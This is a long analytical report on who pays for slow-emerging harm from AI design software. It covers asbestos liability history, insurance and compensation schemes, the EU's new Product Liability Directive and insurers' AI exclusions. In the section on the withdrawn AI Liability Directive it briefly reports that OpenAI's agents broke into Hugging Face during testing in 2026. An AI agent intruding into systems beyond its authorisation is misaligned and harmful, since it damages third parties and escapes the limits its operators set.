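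Few other states adopted the rule, and courts mostly refused to apply it to asbestos because products varied so much in the type and amount of fibre they released. The same objection would apply to AI design tools. If the flat owners could not discover which tool had sized their slab, market share would be a poor guide to each vendor's responsibility, since a vendor with few customers might account for most of the bad slabs.

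### Old policies, new claims

A ruling on cause helps a claimant only if someone can pay. In asbestos cases, much of the money came from insurance that firms had bought decades before. An insurer that sold an American manufacturer an occurrence policy for 1970 based the premium on the claims it had seen so far, which were few. In 1973 a federal appeals court held manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn of the danger, and claims multiplied. The insurer still had to pay, because the 1970 policy covered injuries in that year no matter when the claims were made.

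Courts then had to decide when the injury had happened. In 1981 a federal appeals court in Washington held that every policy in force between the first exposure and the appearance of the disease had to cover it, so one worker's illness could involve 20 or 30 annual policies. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the insurer covering an employer when the worker breathed in the dust must pay, even though the tumour developed decades later.

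These rulings depended on the fact that exposure starts the process that ends in the tumour. The same reasoning would not apply to a slab that stays undamaged until it cracks.

The losses nearly destroyed Lloyd's of London, an insurance market in which wealthy individuals, known as Names, backed policies with everything they owned. Groups of Names formed syndicates for one year at a time. After three years, a syndicate usually closed its accounts by paying a later one to take over any remaining claims. People who joined in the 1980s could therefore become liable for American asbestos policies written before they were born. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on the years 1988 to 1992. Storms and other disasters caused part of the loss, but old asbestos and pollution claims were also a major cause. Many Names were ruined. Some alleged that Lloyd's had recruited them to dilute losses it knew were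 coming, but the English courts rejected this claim of fraud. In 1996 Lloyd's moved the old liabilities into a separate company, Equitas, so that the market could continue.

Insurers responded by limiting how long they could be liable. Claims-made policies had already spread in professional insurance, and in 1986 the American industry introduced a standard claims-made form for general business liability. An insurer using this form knows soon after the policy year ends which claims it faces. Many businesses disliked the form, and occurrence cover remained common in general liability, but it excluded asbestos.

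Insurers are still paying asbestos claims under the old policies. *Mesothelioma deaths continue to fall*, a commentary on the 2026 figures by the law firm Weightmans, concludes that insurers are past the peak of the epidemic, more than 40 years after Britain's heaviest use of asbestos ended.

### A trust that pays about five cents on the dollar

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was solvent and profitable, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more. An ordinary bankruptcy would have divided its assets among people who were already ill and left nothing for those who became ill later.

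The court instead approved a plan under which the company put cash, insurance money and a large part of its own shares into a trust, which opened in 1988. Anyone with an asbestos claim against Manville, then or in the future, had to bring it to the trust and could not sue the reorganised company. A court-appointed representative negotiated for people who were not yet ill. Congress wrote this model into bankruptcy law in 1994, and dozens of other companies have used it since.

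The Manville trust began by paying claims in full and had almost run out of cash by 1990. Its planners had expected at most about 100,000 claims over its lifetime, but more than that arrived in the first few years. Under a new plan in 1995, the trust paid 10% of each claim's agreed value. It halved that share in 2001 and has adjusted it several times since. In the early 2020s the share was 5.1%, so the trust paid $17,850 on a mesothelioma claim with a standard value of $350,000.

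Many victims can also claim from other trusts, because they worked with several firms' products. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, counted 60 trusts with about 37 billion dollars in total. They had paid 3.3 million claims since 1988, and the median trust paid 25% of a claim's value. The trusts reach many people cheaply, but how much each person gets depends on which companies' products they handled and how accurately someone in the 1980s or 1990s estimated the number of future victims. The Manville trust paid its first claimants far more than people who had the same disease ten years later.

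Lawsuits were an expensive way to compensate people. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that by 2002 about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims, and that businesses and insurers had spent $70 billion. Claimants kept about 42% of that money after legal costs.

### When neither the employer nor the insurer can be found

Employers' liability insurance has been compulsory in Britain since 1972, but that does not help a worker whose employer has dissolved and whose policy nobody can find. From 1999, employers had to keep their insurance certificates for 40 years, long enough for a typical case of mesothelioma to appear. The government scrapped this duty in 2008. Insurers set up an office in 2011 to trace old policies, and Parliament passed the Mesothelioma Act in 2014 for workers whose policies still could not be traced.

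Under the Act, a worker whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos can claim a lump sum based on his age if neither the employer nor its insurer can be traced. The scheme first paid 80% of what a court would typically award, and raised this to 100% for people diagnosed from 10 February 2015. It makes roughly 200 to 300 payments a year, averaging well over £100,000.

Companies that sell employers' liability insurance today fund the scheme through an annual levy, in proportion to their market share. An insurer may therefore pay for workers whose employers it never covered. The scheme's defenders answered that insurers as a group had collected premiums for these workers and then lost the paperwork. The levy is easier to sustain than a fixed trust because the government can raise it the following year if more people fall ill than expected, whereas the Manville trust could only cut payments.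 The levy does require that there still be insurers to charge, which compulsory insurance more or less guarantees.

The scheme excludes anyone diagnosed before 25 July 2012, the day ministers announced it, as well as the self-employed and people who breathed in fibres from a relative's work clothes. These people can usually get only a smaller lump sum from the state. A separate state benefit for industrial injuries requires no proof of fault. The Health and Safety Executive reports that 1,680 new mesothelioma cases qualified for it in 2024, equal to a little under four-fifths of the number of deaths from the disease that year. The benefit reaches far more people than the levy-funded scheme but replaces much less of their losses.

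Switzerland's compensation fund is newer and weaker. Government, industry and victims' groups agreed on it after the *Howald Moor* ruling, and it opened in July 2017. By November 2021 it had allocated more than 10 million francs and supported over 100 people with mesothelioma. Applicants had to give up any right to sue, and could not appeal to a court if the fund refused them. At first it accepted only people whose symptoms had appeared after 2005, which excluded Marcel Jann's family. It did not move the date back to 1996 until March 2022. The European Court of Human Rights welcomed the fund in principle, but held that the family had been entitled to ignore it and continue their case.

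## The European Union's product liability rules for AI software

In the European Union, the right to sue the maker of a defective product has so far ended ten years after the maker put it on the market, even if the illness it caused took longer to appear. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this limit to up to 25 years for illnesses that are slow to emerge. It also settles an old dispute over whether software is a product by counting software, including AI, as one. The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

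Like the 1985 directive it replaces, the new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person must prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The old rules still apply to products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. The original text set the start date one day later, but the European Union corrected it in May 2026.

### Software as a product, and who answers for it

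The rules apply whether the customer installs the software, reaches it through a browser or rents it by subscription. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The rules do not cover free open-source software if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a paid product is liable for the software's defects.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so the publisher of an e-book with a wrong dosage table is not strictly liable under it. How this applies to AI is unclear, because much of what AI produces is information. If a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a medicine, its maker may argue that she was harmed by a text, like the reader of a bad book. She can reply that a defective program produced the text and that, according to the directive's preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". Her argument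 seems stronger, but no court has yet decided the question.

A design file that controls a machine, such as a 3D printer, is a product in its own right, but a drawing that a contractor reads and follows probably is not. Someone hurt because of a bad drawing would therefore have to sue over the software that produced it.

The injured person can sue several companies besides the developer. A business that puts its own brand on someone else's AI system is liable as if it had made it. So is anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which can include the developer of a model inside another company's tool. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, though a foreign vendor that sells software directly over the internet may have neither.

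A professional who only uses an AI tool is not its manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT and remains liable for mistakes under the ordinary rules. But the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, so an engineering firm that trained its own sizing program could be strictly liable for it, while a competitor that rents one would not be.

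A vendor cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a clause capping damages at the subscription fee has no effect on her claim. It also cannot reduce what it owes her because a third party made a mistake too. If a doctor or engineer reviewing the AI's work should have caught the error and did not, the vendor still owes the victim the full amount, though it may be able to recover part of it from the professional under national law.

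### Which losses count

The directive compensates people, not companies. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. The old 500-euro deduction for property damage has gone. Some examples show where the boundaries lie:

| What happens | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
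| An AI-controlled heater burns down a family's house | Yes, but not for the heater itself |
| The same fire destroys a workshop used only for business | No |
| An AI system overlooks a tumour, and the patient's treatment starts too late | Yes, if the system was defective |
| A program permanently deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for the financial loss |
| A recruitment program rejects applicants because of their age | No |
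| An AI agent makes bad trades and loses a customer's savings | No |

The last two rows describe pure economic loss and discrimination, which do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive does not change that. Victims may still have claims under contract, data protection or equality law, but they lose the advantages of strict liability. This exclusion covers much of the harm that AI-assisted decisions could do slowly and unnoticed, such as years of unjustified credit refusals. It probably also covers the cost of strengthening a weak structure, like the slab in the hypothetical block, before it has damaged anything.

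### Ten years, or 25 for a slow illness

Two time limits apply. The claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. She must also sue within a long-stop period, which EU law calls an expiry period. It normally ends ten years after the product was placed on the market, meaning its first supply in the EU in the course of business. If the latency of a personal injury prevented her from suing within those ten years, the long-stop is 25 years.

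Suppose a company places an AI system for planning radiotherapy on the market on 1 March 2027. A woman is treated that June, and a flaw in the system exposes her healthy tissue to more radiation than her doctors intended. She feels well until June 2047, when doctors find a second cancer caused by the radiation. The ordinary ten-year limit passed in March 2037, but she had no illness to sue over then, so her final deadline is 25 years after the system went on the market, 1 March 2052. If she learns of the flaw and the company's identity when she is diagnosed, she has until June 2050 to sue. If she learns of them only in 2051, she has until 1 March 2052.

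For example, a company might sell a home lift in March 2027 whose AI controller mishandles a rare combination of sensor readings. The combination first occurs in May 2047, when the lift drops and a man breaks his hip. He has no claim under the directive, because his right to sue ended in March 2037, ten years after the lift was sold. The 25-year limit applies only when the injury is latent, and his was obvious at once. It does not matter that the flaw had been latent for 20 years.

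The preamble's reason for the ten-year limit is that products age and safety standards rise. That is a reasonable argument for the lift's cables but a weaker one for its controller, because code does not wear out and the mistake that dropped the lift in 2047 was already there in 2027. Still, the controller's sensors do age, and the maker could fairly say that it never designed the controller to work with 20-year-old sensors.

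The 25 years also run from the product's date, not from the patient's exposure. If the hospital were still using the 2027 system in 2035, a patient treated then who fell ill 20 years later would be three years too late to claim. The *Howald Moor* ruling called this kind of result into question.

The directive's definitions do not settle when its ten-year limit on liability starts for software that customers use online. Each kettle from a factory has its own date of supply, but an online service may have only one, the day it launched. Someone who subscribes in 2035 to a service launched in 2027 would have two years of protection left if the limit runs from launch, or ten if each new subscription counts as a separate supply. For a popular service that runs for many years, the start date could matter more than the length of the limit.

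### Updates and learning

Makers of ordinary goods can defend themselves by showing that the product was probably sound when they sold it. The directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update, a lack of updates needed for safety, or a substantial modification, as long as these were within the maker's control. Control lasts as long as the maker can send updates. A company that designs a product able to learn and develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

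The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a company may have to pay for harm caused by its failure to provide an update needed to keep its product safe. A user who neglects to install an available update may receive less compensation.

A maker's continuing control over a product widens what it is liable for but does not extend the liability period. Suppose the lift company sends out an update in January 2036 that introduces a new fault. A man hurt by it in February 2037 can sue, but only until 1 March, when the original ten years end. A man hurt in April has no claim, although the faulty code is only 15 months old. He could argue that the update is itself software, and so a product with its own ten-year period. The preamble weighs against this, since it provides that updates short of a substantial modification do not affect the original period.

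A substantial modification starts a new ten-year liability period. Where product safety law has its own test for such a change, that test applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and must create a new hazard or make an existing one worse or different. An AI system's own learning can cause such a modification, in which case the new period starts when the change happens. That date could be very hard to establish if the system changed gradually over several years.

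American law on small aircraft handles replacements differently. Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in 1994 to help manufacturers that blamed lawsuits over old aircraft for their industry's decline. It generally bars suits over accidents that happen more than 18 years after delivery to the first buyer. But a replacement or added part gets its own 18 years for accidents it causes. For example, an aircraft delivered in 1995 might receive a new fuel pump in 2010. If an original wing fails in 2020, the victims cannot sue the aircraft's maker, because the 18 years ended in 2013. If the pump fails in 2020, they can sue the pump's maker within the ordinary limitation period, because the pump's 18 years run until 2028.

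Under a similar rule, the lift company would be liable until January 2046 for accidents caused by its January 2036 update, but not for other accidents. In *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter* (2000), a federal appeals court treated a helicopter's flight manual as a part, so that revising it could start a new liability period. Such a rule would suit software written in separate pieces. It would be harder to apply to a neural network, because retraining can change the whole network at once and nobody can identify which part was replaced.

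The American law also removes the cut-off for a manufacturer that knowingly hid relevant safety information from the aviation regulator. The directive has no such exception, so Justice Ginsburg's objection about polluters applies to it too. Victims might still be able to sue for negligence or fraud under national law.

### What a new model version would count as

AI vendors often replace the model underneath a service while keeping the service's name. Whether that starts a new ten years depends on the test for substantial modification. For an AI tool launched in March 2027, the likely results are these:

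| Change | Probable treatment | End of the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor fixes a bug in 2030 | Ordinary update | March 2037 |
| The vendor swaps in a more accurate model in 2031, as planned | Ordinary update | March 2037 |
| A new model in June 2034 gives the tool an unforeseen function that brings new risks | Substantial modification | June 2044 |
| The vendor launches a separate tool in June 2034 and keeps selling the old one | New product | June 2044 for the new tool, March 2037 for the old |
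| A customer retrains the model for a riskier purpose in June 2034 and sells the result | Substantial modification by the customer, who becomes a manufacturer | June 2044 for claims against the customer |

The second row is the most debatable. The test depends on function and risk, not on how much of the old software remains, though a claimant could make a good argument in everyday terms that a newly trained model shares only a name with its predecessor. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has a similar test for the systems it regulates, and that test also depends on what the provider foresaw at the start.

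Vendors have a reason to write broad risk assessments, because the more future changes a company foresees in 2027, the fewer can restart the liability period. A careful company would write a broad assessment anyway, so a court could not easily tell whether a vendor was acting out of caution or trying to limit its liability. The assessment would also have to show how the company planned to control those risks, and a claimant could later use that against it.

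This could greatly affect people hurt late in a tool's life. By 2037, a tool that has run continuously since 2027 might contain a model only a few months old, and a person injured by that model would have no claim against the vendor under the directive.

### Proving a defect in software

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is easy to apply to a lift that drops but much harder to apply to an AI system that reads scans, because every such system misses some tumours, as do doctors. Nobody has settled what rate of error the public must accept, or whether a system that does better than most doctors can still be defective for a patient whose tumour it missed. A vendor's release of a better version does not by itself show that the earlier one was defective.

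The directive helps claimants with evidence. Once someone has presented enough to make a claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The directive then lets courts presume certain facts, which the defendant may try to disprove:

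- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.
- It presumes either or both if the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

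The rule for cases where proof is too difficult was written with AI in mind. A claimant does not have to explain a model's inner workings to show that proof is too difficult. She must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, so a court cannot find against a vendor merely because its software is opaque.

For products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, a court may also find an item defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule could suit AI well because every copy of a given model version is identical. If one patient proved that the 2027 radiotherapy system miscalculated doses, later patients might not have to prove it again.

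These rules will probably work better for harms that appear after three years than for harms that appear after 20. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, and the directive does not require anyone to keep it. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation for ten years but may delete the automatic logs after as little as six months. A company sued over radiotherapy in 2047 could truthfully say it no longer has either. A court might treat this as a failure to disclose and presume a defect, but the directive does not clearly provide for that. The patient would then depend on the hospital's records, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

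National laws will also differ on disclosure. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents from information it already has, while Finland's draft limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing.

### Flaws that nobody could have found

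Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defence matters most for late-appearing harm, since a danger that takes 20 years to appear is more likely to be one that science had not yet recognised.

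The defence may be harder to use for software that its maker still controls after release. The directive refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was within the maker's control, and does not settle which of these times counts. One passage of the preamble mentions only the period of control, while another repeats both. If the period of control counts, and researchers published a way to detect the radiotherapy flaw in 2032 while the company could still send updates, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the flaw was undiscoverable in 2027. This would give companies an unfortunate incentive to cut off updates early, since doing so may preserve the defence.

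The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the particular defect. AI vendors may argue, correctly, that nobody can foresee everything a large model will do, but this is not enough. If a model gives wrong doses for small patients, anyone who tested it on small patients would find the problem, so the defence should fail. It has a better chance where the fault appears only under a combination of inputs that no known testing method would have found.

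Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product, but they must show that these are proportionate and serve the public interest, and wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Finland has long excluded the defence and plans to continue. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary limits the defence for medicines used as instructed, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. Freeman and colleagues list Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden among the other states that are keeping the defence. A state that wanted AI companies to bear the risk of unknown flaws would have to justify the exclusion to the Commission.

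### Which countries have passed the law

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith described the position in late summer:

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
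| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the new law in November, before a vote planned for the 25th. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives the law's proposed starting date as 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline.

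If an EU country is late in writing the directive into national law, someone injured there cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. A victim who loses out may be able to claim damages from the state, though that is a poor substitute for suing the vendor.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

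In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for harm that product liability does not cover. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company was at fault, a court could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The proposal would have helped a job applicant whom a biased program rejected, for example. It covered companies that use AI as well as those that make it. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

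*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that the EU needs less regulation.

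The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks from autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law. One of those he named, Axel Voss, is himself from the centre-right, so the split does not follow party lines exactly.

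Kokalari's argument is partly persuasive, because companies have not yet had to comply with the whole AI Act and nobody knows how well it will work. But the Act mainly lets regulators demand information and impose fines, and fines do not compensate the injured person. Van Sparrentak's comparison with the charger is also weaker than it sounds, because the product liability directive already treats AI software much like a charger when it causes physical injury.

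The gap she identified is clearer during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. A company hacked in this way cannot claim under the product liability directive, which compensates only people. A claim by a person harmed during a test might also fail, since a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service.

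Reviving the 2022 proposal would do little about late harm. It would have made fault easier to prove but left limitation periods to national law, so it would not have helped the man in the lift if his country's time limit for negligence claims had also run out.

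## Insurers' exclusions for AI and the cover on offer

Engineers can seldom pay for the damage when their buildings fail, and NSPE notes that design firms typically keep few assets or cash reserves. A claim against a firm is therefore in practice a claim on its insurance. Until recently, American liability policies rarely mentioned AI, and insurers paid for its mistakes as they would for any others. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Since August 2025, insurers have been filing AI exclusions with state regulators, and a few have begun to sell cover for AI.

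### What the exclusions remove

A building defect can lead to claims under two kinds of policy. General liability insurance pays when a business injures people or damages their property, and a contractor relies on it if part of a building collapses. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays for mistakes in advice or design. The engineer relies mainly on it because general liability policies usually exclude professional work.

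The standard exclusions are for general liability. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most American general liability insurers build their policies. It published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, for use from January 2026. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from a trade association of insurance agents, describes three optional forms:

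| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes, if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The last form directly affects cover for late harm, because contractors rely on completed-work cover after a job closes. CG 40 47 has much the same effect on an ordinary general liability policy, which normally includes that cover.

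The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition leaves out conventional structural programs, which solve equations that their programmers wrote, but it probably includes a trained model that proposes a slab's thickness, since a thickness is a response. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a note from the law firm Cohen Seglias, gives a flawed AI-generated structural calculation as an example of what insurers could refuse to cover.

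The words "arising out of" are also broad. The broker Gallagher's alert *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Rosanes (2026) writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim on that project.

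Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own that do reach professional liability. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for errors and omissions policies and policies that protect company directors, removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by the policyholder or anyone else, whether or not the AI is generative. Hamilton has excluded generative AI from professional liability policies since 2024. Its wording, quoted on the law firm blog Policyholder Pulse, excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" the technology.

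The word "alleged" could matter a great deal to the flat owners. If they sue the software vendor as well as the engineer, they have to allege that the AI tool made the mistake. The engineer's insurer might then refuse to pay because of that allegation, even if the real cause was a dimension she typed in wrongly. The owners' lawyer would then have a reason to plead ordinary carelessness against the engineer and not mention AI, which would weaken the case against the vendor.

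### How widely insurers use them

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states presumably adds 40 records, so the number of insurers is much smaller. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", reports that seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings between January and late April, and that regulators rejected under 1% of them. About 40% were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a firm's ordinary cover runs out. If a block of flats collapsed, the claims could exhaust the contractor's ordinary cover and leave it with no insurance for the rest.

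An insurer that files an exclusion form gains permission to use it but may hold it for later. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them. He defended the forms, saying that underwriters who cannot exclude a risk might refuse to insure the customer at all.

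Exclusions seem to be rarer in professional liability cover, which matters more for the engineer. Brokers interviewed for *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* (Insurance Insider US, May 2026) said most of these policies still did not mention AI, though they had seen sweeping exclusions on some policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities. Some insurers had instead set a lower limit for AI claims. Competition discourages insurers from going further. NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) summarises a 2025 survey in which nearly all the responding insurers called the market for engineers' and architects' cover stable and buyer-friendly. Most said their underwriters did not yet use AI as a criterion, although they were starting to ask firms how they review AI-assisted work. *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026* (Araullo,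 2026) reports that 73% of 15 leading insurers in this market planned modest price rises, partly because of AI.

Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers sell cover, so he has an interest in saying this, but courts have yet to settle how far the exclusions reach. An engineer who signs a slab design in 2027 can probably still buy a policy that would pay for an AI tool's mistake, but if the slab cracks in 2046, the 2027 policy will not determine whether the claim is covered.

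### Exclusions that arrive after the design

Most designers hold claims-made policies, which usually cover work going back to an agreed date. The engineer's 2040 policy would therefore cover her 2027 design, but on whatever terms her insurer offers in 2040.

Suppose she renews every January, and in January 2040 her insurer adds an absolute AI exclusion after a large loss involving another firm. The insurer would pay if the flat owners claimed in December 2039 but not if they claimed in February 2040, although she has bought cover for 13 years without a break and the design has not changed. Claims-made policies often let a policyholder report a problem that may lead to a claim, so that a later claim falls under the policy in force at the time of the report. That would help if someone had told her about a crack, but not if nobody had noticed the flaw.

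Under an occurrence policy, the wording in force when the slab cracks would govern, but for slow diseases it may be the wording in force when the person was exposed. Suppose a contractor uses an AI tool to plan dust control on a site in 2028, and a worker there develops lung disease in 2055. If courts followed the asbestos rulings, the contractor's 2028 occurrence policy would have to pay, even if insurers had added an exclusion in 2040. But if the 2028 policy already contained CG 40 47, the worker's exposure would be permanently uninsured. For latent injuries, the exclusions insurers are adding now therefore matter most, whereas a designer with claims-made cover is more exposed to future exclusions.

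An engineer who stops working can buy run-off cover, which American insurers often sell as an "extended reporting period" or "tail". For a single payment, the insurer accepts claims for a set number of years on the terms of the last policy. An engineer who retired in 2039 with a ten-year tail would be covered for a claim made in 2046, while a partner who kept working and renewed with the 2040 exclusion would not. If a firm buys run-off a year at a time, the insurer can change the terms at each renewal.

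Firms whose victims will need run-off cover are often the least likely to buy it. An insolvent firm has no money for the premium, and its liquidator works for the existing creditors. A solvent company that is closing down gains little from paying, because a claimant cannot collect from it once it has distributed its assets. If another firm buys the practice, its insurer may decline to cover the old designs. A retiring engineer who is personally liable for her mistakes and could lose her house has the best reason to buy, but even she may stop paying after a few years without a claim. French builders' cover avoids this problem because the premium paid at the start buys ten years on fixed terms, unless the insurer fails, as Elite did.

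### One flaw in 2,000 buildings

AI can also make design mistakes harder to insure. Lyons writes that it can turn an isolated error into a systemic one, as when a badly calibrated inspection system passes a whole production run and leads to thousands of identical claims at once. Buildings that were all designed with one AI tool could have the same problem.

Take an insurer that covers the designers of 2,000 buildings, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious defect. It should expect 10 defects. If the errors are independent, as when 2,000 engineers each make their own mistakes, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from 10, is

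√(2,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 3.2

If every design came from one tool, and a single flaw either affects all the buildings or none, the expected number is still 10, but the standard deviation is

2,000 × √(0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 141

| Source of the errors | Expected defects | Standard deviation | Chance of any defect | Defects from one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10 | 3.2 | Almost 100% | 1 |
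| 20 unrelated tools, 100 buildings each | 10 | 32 | 9.5% | 100 |
| One tool for every building | 10 | 141 | 0.5% | 2,000 |

Suppose each defect costs 2 million dollars, so that the expected loss is 20 million dollars, or 10,000 dollars per building. Insurers charge more than the expected loss to allow for bad luck, and a simple rule is to add a fraction of the standard deviation. If that fraction is 10%, the price per building is about 10,300 dollars for independent errors and 24,100 dollars for the shared flaw. The average risk to owners and engineers is the same in both cases, but the insurer has to charge more than twice as much to cover the shared flaw.

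Reserves are a bigger difficulty. If errors are independent, a reserve of 40 million dollars would be enough more than 99% of the time. With one shared flaw, the loss is either zero or 4 billion dollars, and the same reserve would cover 1% of a 4 billion dollar loss. Insuring more buildings does not help, because 4,000 that depend on the same tool would double the possible loss. The insurer also learns very little from experience, since 199 times out of 200 it sees no claims and its prices look far too high. A rival could undercut it and prosper for years, much as the low-cost insurers did in France.

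An insurer would normally pass part of such a large risk to reinsurers. But if engineers insured elsewhere rent the same software, the reinsurers receive claims from all the engineers' insurers together. Reinsurers would probably respond by capping what they pay on claims involving any one tool, or by excluding AI, and insurers would then have to pass those limits on. The middle row of the table suggests a more useful response. An insurer that covered no more than 100 buildings per tool would cut the standard deviation by more than three-quarters. It would have to ask every engineer which tools they used, though, and two products that run on the same model might count as one tool.

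The all-or-none case is extreme, because a real flaw would affect only some layouts and some engineers would catch it. With a shared flaw, unlike independent mistakes, the first failure is also a warning about all the other buildings, provided someone kept a record of which tool designed them. Designers on claims-made cover who hear of the failure can report their buildings to their current insurer at once, but an insurer that hears first may exclude the tool at the next renewal.

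### AI cover now on sale

Law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes explicit AI cover as at an early stage and not yet widely adopted. Several of the products on offer suit technology companies better than builders. In September 2026 the insurer Beazley confirmed that its cyber and technology errors and omissions policies cover AI, and CFC added AI cover to its policies for financial institutions, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions dedicated products from Munich Re and from Armilla, a start-up working with the Lloyd's market.

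The policy from Testudo, another company selling through Lloyd's, comes closer to covering the engineer's problem. Big "I" says it was designed to cover bodily injury and property damage from relying on AI output, clients' financial losses from AI errors, defamation and infringement, and accidental disclosure of data. It is meant for companies that use other firms' generative AI. Testudo would not insure developers, vendors or firms that customise a model to build their own system, so an engineering firm that adapted a model to size slabs could not buy the policy.

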